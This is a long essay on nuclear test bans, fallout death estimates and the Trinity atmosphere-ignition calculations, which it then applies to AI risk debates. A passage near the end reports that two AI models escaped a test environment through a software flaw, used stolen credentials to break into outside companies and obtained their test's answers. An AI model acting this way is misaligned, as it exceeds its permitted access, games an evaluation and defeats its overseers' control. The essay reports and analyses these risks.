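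The arsenals grew as well. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The treaty had no obvious effect on these numbers. According to the Arms Control Association, the great majority of all tests served to develop weapons or study their effects.

In 1974 the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating were still holding up the treaty in the US Senate in the 1980s. By then both sides could easily detect an explosion of that size, but they disagreed over how to calculate its exact yield from the shaking of the ground.

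### Why the death estimates differ

Estimates of the harm from atmospheric testing range from a few hundred cancers to several million deaths. Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different populations. Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, cites forecasts by US government scientists of 170 to 500 extra cancers among the islanders. The same rate in the United States of the 1950s would have meant 2 to 6 million extra cancers.

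The best-known work on Americans is the National Cancer Institute's study of iodine-131 from the Nevada tests. Its scientists estimated people's doses by reconstructing how much iodine landed in each county, how much passed into cows' milk and how much milk people of different ages drank. From these doses, researchers estimated in 1999 that the iodine would cause 49,000 thyroid cancers, with an uncertainty range of about 11,000 to 212,000. Most thyroid cancers are curable, so the number of deaths would be lower. Mangano also cites a 2002 federal estimate that fallout caused 15,000 American deaths from all cancers.

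Another federal study, *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout*, puts the American population's combined dose from five radioactive substances inside the body at 66,000 sieverts. At the same cancer risks as before, this dose would cause roughly 1,700 to 6,600 deaths. The study leaves out radiation from the ground and fallout from Nevada, so a total on the order of 15,000 deaths is plausible.

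In a 2017 working paper, the economist Keith Meyers estimated that fallout caused between 340,000 and 690,000 American deaths from 1951 to 1973, at least 20 times the federal figure. Meyers compared counties' death rates as their exposure to fallout rose and fell, using the National Cancer Institute's estimates of iodine-131 in milk to measure exposure. This method needs no assumption about how dangerous a given dose is, and it can detect deaths from causes other than cancer. But it also attributes to fallout the effects of anything else that changed in the same counties at the same time, such as farming conditions or migration. If Meyers's estimate is right, fallout was many times more deadly per unit of dose than studies of the bomb survivors suggest. Hidden differences between counties are a simpler explanation for the high estimate, though nobody can rule out that both played a part.

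Research on stored baby teeth has a similar difficulty. In 2001 staff at Washington University found 85,000 teeth from the St. Louis survey in an old ammunition bunker, in envelopes with the donors' names. Mangano's group traced some donors and found that those who had died of cancer by the age of 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as healthy donors. Strontium levels rose so steeply from one birth year to the next that a small difference in birth dates between the two groups could explain this. Mangano calls the findings inconclusive. In the 2023 paper, Mangano and colleagues report that cancer deaths in several areas with heavy fallout exceeded those in the states with the least, but people in different states also differ in smoking, income and medical care. Studying the teeth could still settle more than regional statistics can, because each tooth records one person's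 exposure.

The highest and most recent global estimate, from Casey-Maslen and Østern, is an eventual toll of two million or more cancer deaths, a quarter of which have already happened, and a similar number of deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Tilman Ruff, who wrote the study's health chapter, told AFP in *They poisoned us* that the risks from radiation are "really much greater than previously thought".

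The estimate of two million cancer deaths is higher than the 100,000 to 400,000 calculated earlier mostly because it covers a longer period. The lower range covers fission products, which gave people a total of about 4 million sieverts, nearly all of it in the 20th century. UNSCEAR expects another 2,500 microsieverts per person from 2000 onwards, which would add 25 million sieverts for a steady world population of 10 billion. Applying the same risks to the combined 29 million sieverts gives 700,000 to 2.9 million deaths. Two million falls within that range, but most of those people have not yet been born, and the estimate is only valid if cancer remains as deadly for thousands of years as it is now.

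The estimates of deaths up to the present are much closer. A quarter of two million is 500,000, not far above the top of the lower range. The deaths from heart disease are more doubtful, because the evidence for them at very low doses is weaker than for cancer.

### Did a partial ban delay a complete one?

Critics argue that the treaty ended the part of testing that frightened people and so relieved the pressure to end the rest. In the preamble, the parties promised to seek an end to all nuclear tests, but they took 33 years to agree on the text of a treaty banning them. During those years they exploded more bombs than they had before 1963. Public money for measuring fallout also ran out, and the US government stopped funding the St. Louis tooth survey in 1970. France's record fits the argument too. After protests over fallout led it to move its tests underground, it carried out another 147,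 and far fewer people objected.

This shows that governments could continue testing more comfortably once the fallout had gone, but not that they would otherwise have accepted a complete ban. Fear of fallout was at its height between 1958 and 1963, and talks on a complete ban still failed over inspections. If the negotiators in Moscow had insisted on one, they would most likely have reached no agreement, and the fallout would have continued.

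Supporters also claim that the treaty opened the way to later agreements. The Option Space calls it scaffolding for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and for the first agreement limiting the superpowers' missiles, in 1972. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation treats it as a precedent for the later test bans. There are some direct links. The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the 1963 promise to end all tests. In January 1991, countries without nuclear weapons used the 1963 treaty's amendment clause to call a conference on turning it into a complete ban. The United States and Britain could block any amendment and opposed this one, so the conference left the treaty unchanged.

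Beyond these links, the claim relies mostly on the order of events. The superpowers had their own reasons to want fewer nuclear states and a limit on missiles, and might have reached both agreements without a test ban. The better seismology that a complete ban needed came from research begun before the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing when the Cold War ended, and neither the treaty's critics nor its supporters had much to do with the timing. The Soviet Union had halted its tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It carried out its last test in October 1990 and declared another halt in 1991. This time the United States followed, with its last test in September 1992, and negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994.

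### Treaties that came before the harm

Some arms control treaties have banned things that nobody had yet done. The Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries signed in December 1959, bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit or on the moon. The Option Space notes that governments negotiated both treaties before any major disaster. They are the clearest evidence from this period that countries can agree on rules for a danger that is still hypothetical.

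Each superpower gave up less by signing the two treaties than it gained by keeping the other out. No government had missiles in Antarctica or bombs in orbit, so no armed service or laboratory stood to lose a programme. Governments also had little military reason to put weapons in either place. A missile on home soil was easier to control than a bomb in orbit and could reach its target faster, since the bomb had to wait for the right moment.

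Inspection was also easier to accept in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty lets each of its original members send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. The Soviet Union agreed to this while it was refusing more than a handful of inspections at home. The principle of inspection was less of an obstacle than what inspectors might find. Instead of the huts and weather instruments they would see in Antarctica, inspectors in Siberia might discover how few missiles the country had.

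These examples support early agreement, but only under favourable conditions. When the Soviet Union found a military use for space, it worked around the rules by developing, in the late 1960s, a missile that would send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. American officials decided this was not a violation. Agreement on nuclear testing was much harder to reach, because by the time serious talks began in 1958, three countries had large programmes that they considered essential to their security. An agreement before 1945 would have been harder still, since the bomb was secret and its builders were at war.

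### Test bans in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including those underground. The negotiations ended that August without the unanimity their rules required, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September (International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty still has not come into force because 44 named countries with nuclear facilities must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

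Most other countries have joined. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a 179th country ratified the treaty shortly before its anniversary and that Moscow blames Washington for the delay. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have exploded nuclear devices since 1996, most recently North Korea in September 2017.

A worldwide network of instruments already monitors the ban. In 1958 experts hoped to detect most underground explosions down to five kilotons. When a scientist suggested that North Korea had conducted a secret nuclear test in the spring of 2010, seismologists at Columbia University ruled out any ordinary underground explosion there larger than one ton. Other details are still hard to establish. Fedchenko reports that estimates of the yield of North Korea's 2017 test ranged from 50 kilotons to a megaton,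 and that the network detected no radioactive gas that could be firmly linked to the explosion.

The old argument about cheating is therefore now about much smaller explosions. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) allows experiments in which nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction, but bans any explosion in which it does, however small. The two can be almost impossible to tell apart from a distance. Earlier in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in a speech on 9 October, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the available seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the treaty were in force, but China and the United States are both among the countries whose ratification it still needs.

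In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that some people took the order to be about missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could lead to others and start an arms race.

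As of Kimball's speech in October, the United States had not carried out the threat, and no country was openly violating the 1996 treaty. Kimball expects a first American explosion to set off a chain of tests by other countries. China would have much to gain from new tests, since it has carried out only 45, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The 1963 treaty remains in force but would allow these tests as long as they took place underground and no debris crossed a border.

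## 1959 to 2010: how far a calculation of impossibility can be trusted

In 1959, 14 years after the Trinity test, *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published Pearl Buck's account of her conversation with Arthur Compton about the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Nautilus says few people had heard of the fear before then, although Bethe had mentioned "much public discussion" of it as early as 1946. Buck's article added a probability, which became the best-known figure for the risk.

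In a passage reprinted by Inside Science, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". By her account, the supposed estimate was "slightly less" than this limit, so the work went on.

Both statements are in Buck's words, not Compton's, and no known calculation could have produced such an estimate. LA-602, the Los Alamos report of 1946, gives no probability, and Compton never saw the wartime calculations. Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Compton may well have named a limit, but probably no one calculated a number just under it.

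The limit was also less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

Later writers changed the number. Horgan gave the odds as slightly less than "one in three million" in 2015 and repeated this in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). The same version appears in the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) and in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. One in three million is a ninth of the original three in a million. These writers also left out the limit and wrote that Compton calculated the odds himself and then approved the test, which makes the decision look more exact than it did even in Buck's article.

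### Dudley's article and Bethe's reply

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His article, "The Ultimate Catastrophe", described a chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core.

Bethe replied in the magazine the next year that there had never been a probability of three in a million, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to add a false argument to the many good ones against it. Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested that ordinary hydrogen in the sea might react after all. The editor ended the exchange by pointing out that this would take conditions like those inside the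 sun.

Bethe had been less categorical soon after the war. According to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In his 1946 article he acknowledged that some scientists might see a "remote chance" that physical theory was wrong on some point.

"Impossible" and "extremely unlikely" can both be right, because probability has two meanings. It can mean how often something would happen over many trials. Air does not burn under a nuclear explosion, so in this sense the chance that the Trinity test would destroy the world was zero, not three in a million. Probability can also mean how confident someone should be, given what they know. The thousandth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but someone who doesn't know it should put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten.

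Bethe's reply to Dudley was about how air behaves, not how sure the physicists should have been in July 1945, when nobody had measured the reaction between nitrogen nuclei. Their early optimism about igniting deuterium gave them some reason for doubt. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that it took until mid-1950 to show conclusively that the original scheme for igniting deuterium would not work.

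### What it would take to burn the air or the sea

Dudley's physics was poor, but his article prompted a much better calculation than the one he distrusted. The government asked the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, to re-examine the question. Within weeks of the article, the laboratory's director replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975).

In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Edward Teller had already asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the ignition calculation from first principles, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan printed in 2023. Breit's group found some better methods but reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected to find a danger, but Teller evidently thought the calculation worth checking.

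By 1975 physicists had measured the nitrogen reactions near the energy at which the nuclei touch. At lower energies the cross section fell as George Gamow's theory of tunnelling predicted. The Livermore physicists also used computers to simulate a 375-megaton explosion in air, more than seven times as powerful as any real one. They gave nitrogen a cross section five times larger than the size of the nuclei suggests, and kept it at 1 barn even at energies so low that the nuclei would almost never fuse. The reactions in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

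Two of the laboratory's physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, developed this work into *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, published in 1979. They asked what conditions any fusion reaction would have to meet to spread indefinitely, instead of testing one bomb after another. They distinguished reactions in which the hot gas and the radiation within it are at about the same temperature from those in which the gas is much hotter than the radiation.

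The gas can be much hotter than the radiation only if the radiation escapes. LA-602 had mainly studied this case, in which the air cools faster than fusion heats it. Batzel wrote that energy losses would exceed the heat from fusion at any plausible temperature, even if nitrogen were many times more reactive than deuterium and tritium, the most reactive fuel known.

If the hot region is so large that it traps its radiation, the two temperatures become equal, and a different limit applies. One can work it out from the figures already given for air:

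- A cubic metre of air contains about 4 × 10²⁵ nitrogen nuclei. If they all fused in pairs and each pair released 17.7 MeV, they would yield 5.7 × 10¹³ joules, or about 14 kilotons of TNT.
- Trapped radiation at a temperature of T kelvin holds 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ × T⁴ joules per cubic metre. Because of the fourth power, even a modest rise in temperature takes a great deal of energy.
- Setting the two equal gives a temperature of about 17 million kelvin, or 0.0014 MeV.

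Batzel gives almost the same limit and notes that more than 99 per cent of the energy would be in the radiation. According to tunnelling theory, the electrical barrier between nitrogen nuclei makes fusion at that temperature rarer by a factor of more than 10^100. Air that had burned completely would therefore still be far too cool to ignite the air next to it. A larger bomb would not change this, and an unknown reaction could not change it much. Even if every pair of nuclei released 27 MeV, the most that two nitrogen nuclei can yield by merging, the temperature would be only 11 per cent higher.

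The physicist J. R. McNally proposed one of the more complicated kinds of burning that LA-602 had left open, in which the fast particles from one fusion strike other nuclei and cause more reactions before they slow down. The Livermore group found that the particles would slow down too quickly and that competing reactions would absorb them. The measured cross sections were also more than ten times too small to keep the chain going.

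Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could carry a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances". They also worked out how different an ocean would have to be. Turchin (2008), in *giant planets ignition*, a message to a mailing list, quotes the passage. If seawater had one deuterium atom for every 300 atoms of ordinary hydrogen, 20 times as much as it really has, the reaction could spread, but starting it would take about 20 million megatons, or 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. (Wellerstein's comment puts the energy at 200 million megatons, ten times too high, so this number has changed in retelling too.)

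The 1979 result also shows a weakness in the 1975 simulations. Batzel's group had modelled a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, and found that the reaction added only 0.006 per cent to the bomb's energy. By Weaver and Wood's calculation, that sea had more than enough deuterium to burn, and the simulated bomb was apparently too small to start it. The real sea is safe either way, but the simulations showed only what 500 megatons would do, while the later analysis did not require guessing the size of the largest bomb.

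Turchin drew an alarming conclusion from the same passage. Weaver and Wood had speculated that deuterium-rich layters might collect on cold giant planets, and that ordinary nuclear explosives could ignite them if deuterium made up about a tenth of the atoms. *Don't Fear the Strangelet*, an essay on the website LessWrong, answers that the dense hydrogen around the cores of Jupiter and Saturn is no more able to burn than seawater.

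Livermore built nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But Weaver and Wood published their calculation in *Physical Review A*, where physicists with no stake in the weapons programme could check it, which nobody had been able to do for the wartime work.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A published calculation can still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2010, examine what this means for very small risks. If an expert reports a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the figure is the chance of catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, one has to allow for the possibility that it is not:

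P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe occurs, and A means that the argument is sound. The expert reports P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same doubts would hardly have changed a reported risk of one in ten. Errors in an argument matter most when a report puts the risk close to zero, because the true risk can then be much higher than reported but hardly any lower.

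Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right, but the model built from it may leave something out. Or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation, as happened with the Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

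They look for evidence of how common such flaws are. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, although lives depend on it. One statistical analysis suggests that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Neither rate applies directly to a physics report, but both make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw is one in a billion.

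LA-602 seems to contain an error. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* describes an attempt to reproduce the report's safety factor, with help from the AI model Claude, which found that the graph relating the temperature of the electrons to that of the nuclei does not match the report's own formula. The three physicists had used the graph to get their minimum safety factor of 1.6. The corrected minimum is higher, so the error overstated the danger.

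That slip shows why the last part of the formula needs as much thought as the chance of a flaw. Most flaws in a safety argument do not mean that the danger is real. If the wartime calculation, when sound, ruled out ignition completely but had a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, the overall risk would depend on how likely one thinks ignition would have been given such a flaw.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of ignition if there was one | Overall chance |
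|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

The middle row just meets the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. There are good reasons to favour something closer to the bottom row. Even if LA-602 was wrong about how fast very hot air cools, Trinity could not have heated the air to anywhere near the temperature at which the error would have mattered. Bethe's comparison with the stars was a further reason that did not depend on the same calculations. For the conclusion to be wrong, a single flaw would have had to defeat all of these arguments, or several flaws would have had to coincide. But the numbers in the table are judgements, and a physicist in 1945 who trusted the theory less could have defended a higher row.

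Ord and colleagues answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. This answers the pencil case but helps less in deciding when a danger has become implausible enough to ignore. Ignition had a plausible mechanism in 1942 and none by 1979, and scientists could find that out only by doing the calculations.

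They also accept that their own paper may be wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million.

### Does Castle Bravo count against the ignition calculation?

Ord thinks the physicists were not justified in being very sure, and his main evidence is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. He argues that the chance of a major error should be under 1 per cent before anyone risks the world. Yet the Bravo designers made a major error about lithium-7 in a similar calculation, even though they had worked on it for much longer and knew more about fusion than anyone did in 1945.

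However, predicting a bomb's yield is harder than showing that air cannot burn. The Bravo designers' estimate could be too high or too low, while the physicists studying ignition needed only a limit and so could use worst-case values.

The strength of this reply depends on the size of the margin. Bravo's yield was two and a half to three times what its designers expected. Bethe's margin for the temperatures a bomb could produce was a factor of at least 10²⁶, so an error as large as Bravo's would have made no difference. But the lowest safety factor in LA-602 was only 1.6, and the same error in the wrong direction would have eliminated it. The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of the claim that air could not burn at any temperature, but only a weak criticism of the claim that Trinity was safe.

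The kind of mistake is more worrying than its size. The designers calculated correctly but left out a reaction, and a worst-case value for one reaction gives no protection against another that nobody has considered. LA-602 covered the other reactions in air that seemed potentially important, but there was no guarantee that its list was complete. The later limit for trapped radiation is much less vulnerable to such an omission, because it depends on how much energy the nitrogen contains, whichever reactions release it.

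Ord also chose Bravo because it went wrong. Designers predicted the yields of many other bombs well enough, and one notorious failure does not show that more than 1 per cent of such calculations fail. But Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, and first attempts are the right comparison for Trinity. The physicists had misjudged fusion fuels before, so a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the wartime work seems, if anything, too low.

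### The safety of particle colliders

Similar questions came up when physicists built machines to smash atomic nuclei and protons together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York, or the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, might destroy the earth. One fear was that a collision might produce a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Others were that it might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or make empty space collapse into a more stable state.

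The usual reply was that cosmic rays have been hitting the moon for billions of years, with more energy than any collider can produce, and have not destroyed it. The comparison is not exact, because debris from a cosmic ray flies on at high speed, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris that has more time to react. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space, how many would end up in new stars, and how often those stars would then explode. They put the risk from the Brookhaven collider at less than two in a billion per year.

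Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, more than a million times the reported risk of two in a billion. That does not make the collider dangerous, but it means the reported figure is weak evidence of how safe it was.

For the larger CERN machine, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) used three arguments about black holes, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left charged ones stuck in the earth. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have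 destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider this much stronger than a single chain of reasoning, though in 2008 they thought the safety report should not settle the question.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That number may be fair if the physics is right, but no one can be that sure of an argument, so a careful person should not bet at those odds.

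### Why survival proves less than it seems to

Five years after the Brookhaven collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the earth having survived so far, but nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if such disasters were common, the few people who existed would live on planets that had escaped them, and would see the same long history of survival that we do.

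Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided this problem by considering when the earth formed. If disasters struck often, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before a disaster could strike. The earth formed rather late, which suggests that disasters are rare. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year, although this relies on a model of how many planets formed at different times.

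The same caution applies to nuclear tests. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* reassures "hardened empiricists" that more than 2,000 nuclear explosions have failed to ignite the air. But nobody would have survived if one had, so human survival alone is weak evidence that Trinity was safe.

The tests also produced evidence that does not depend on anyone's survival. LA-602 recognised that a fire in the air could start and then go out. People far enough away would have survived such a fire and could have measured the extra energy. Observers measured yields and watched fireballs cool in test after test without finding any sign that the nitrogen was burning. The laboratory measurements of nitrogen are better evidence still, because an alarming result would have harmed no one.

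### Nuclear winter

While physicists were rechecking whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, they had barely begun to study another possible global threat from nuclear weapons. In a large nuclear war, soot from many burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the earth for long enough to ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Ord considers human extinction a real possibility, but he says that nobody knows how severe the cooling would be or how long it would last.

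Scientists had already studied some of the long-term effects of nuclear war. *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982) drew on a National Academy of Sciences study from 1975, the year of Dudley's article, and on a 1970 symposium about crops and livestock after a nuclear attack. But scientists did not seriously study the cooling effect of smoke until the early 1980s, when Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and others developed the idea. By then the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

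Unlike ignition of the atmosphere, nuclear winter would take a war, so no calculation about it before Trinity could have shown whether the test was safe. It also depends more on soot and weather than on nuclear reactions, and the physicists who checked whether nitrogen would fuse had no reason to come across it. The public had known that nuclear weapons could cause large fires since August 1945, when much of Hiroshima burned down.

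## 2015 to 2026: the two cases in the argument over artificial intelligence

In 2015, Horgan published Bethe's account of the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Over the next eleven years, people who feared that advanced AI could escape human control used the episode both as a model and as a warning for the companies building such AI. Some also cited the test ban treaty as a precedent for limiting AI by international agreement.

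Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission reporting to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". McNamara (2024) warns in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that leaders who talk of an arms race intensify the competition and encourage unsafe practices. Ord thinks racing Germany to the bomb was reasonable given what scientists knew, but adds that Germany never came close and that Soviet spies used the American work to speed up their own country's bomb.

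### A second team

Ord wrote his 2022 study of the bomb project partly for people developing AI. He called it an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and listed some differences: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies might do much of the work. His two remedies for the wartime ignition check, a red team and a separate second group of physicists, are easy to transfer to AI, and a company could adopt both without waiting for a law or for a rival to do the same.

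The ignition calculation is weak evidence for using a second team, because the first team's conclusion was right. Ord's history contains better examples. American physicists assumed for about two years that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle, until the British pointed out the error. British physicists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and the Americans corrected them. Nobody corrected the Germans when they made the same mistake about graphite, so they relied on heavy water from a single plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. None of these points was especially difficult, but the teams got them wrong once and did not check again.

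In the first two cases, the correction came from another country's independent programme. A red team inside an AI company would share its colleagues' data, tools and employer, and so probably many of their mistakes. The physicists could also settle an argument about graphite by measuring it again, whereas two teams that disagree about whether a future AI system will obey its makers have no agreed measurement to settle the question.

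### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had worked with Bostrom on collider risks, called on AI companies to do a safety calculation like the one he believed Compton had done before Trinity. The Guardian reported the proposal in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He said companies had to "calculate the percentage" before building superintelligence, a system superior to humans in every respect. Tegmark himself calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

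Compton probably never calculated a probability of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists who studied ignition reported a safety factor instead, and anyone with access to their report could check each number behind it. Tegmark's proposal would produce a percentage, which is easier to quote but harder to check. The percentage would be most useful if companies also had to publish their reasoning, so that critics could attack the weakest step.

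As with the collider estimates, an error in the argument would matter much more for a reassuring answer than for an alarming one. Suppose there is an even chance that Tegmark's calculation is wrong, and that the chance of losing control is 10 per cent if it is. The overall probability falls from 90 to 50 per cent, which is still alarming. Now suppose a company puts the chance of losing control at one in a million, but there is a one in ten chance that its reasoning is wrong, in which case the chance is again 10 per cent. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100, ten thousand times the company's figure. A rough calculation could therefore justify concern about superintelligence but could not show that it was safe.

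Tegmark hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the "political will" for international safety rules. Their agreement would be more convincing if they had used different methods, and also if the figure was alarming, because they all profit from a reassuring one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, many employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon do much of the work of AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that, because of "intense competitive pressure", no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

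The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

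A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed a security breach by its own systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

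The signatories did not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The closest precedent for their request is the 1958 Geneva conference of experts, where scientists studied how to detect nuclear tests before their governments had agreed to stop testing.

Several signatories added their own nuclear comparisons. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, which also offered great benefits and great dangers. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can create better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

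Gao's comparison can be made more exact by matching the number of further fissions that each fission causes with the size of the further improvement that each improvement in AI leads to. If a 10 per cent gain in AI's research ability leads to a further 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the gains shrink towards zero and add up to about a fifth. If it leads to 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent and so on, the gains keep growing. Nobody has measured this number for AI as directly as physicists measured the neutrons from fission in 1939. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, but that figure does not measure how much faster the next model arrives.

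Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran the test anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead people to take similarly excessive risks with AI.

Before Trinity, the theorists examined the fear that the bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air and satisfied themselves that it would not. They had good reasons, although without outside review they could not remove all doubt. The history therefore does not support the version in which the physicists went ahead believing that they might end the world, which would have made Trinity a precedent for reckless gambling.

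The history of fallout better supports Zhao's point about competition. At both Trinity and Castle Bravo, officials accepted a known danger to people downwind in order to keep to a military timetable.

### Draft treaties and shared goals

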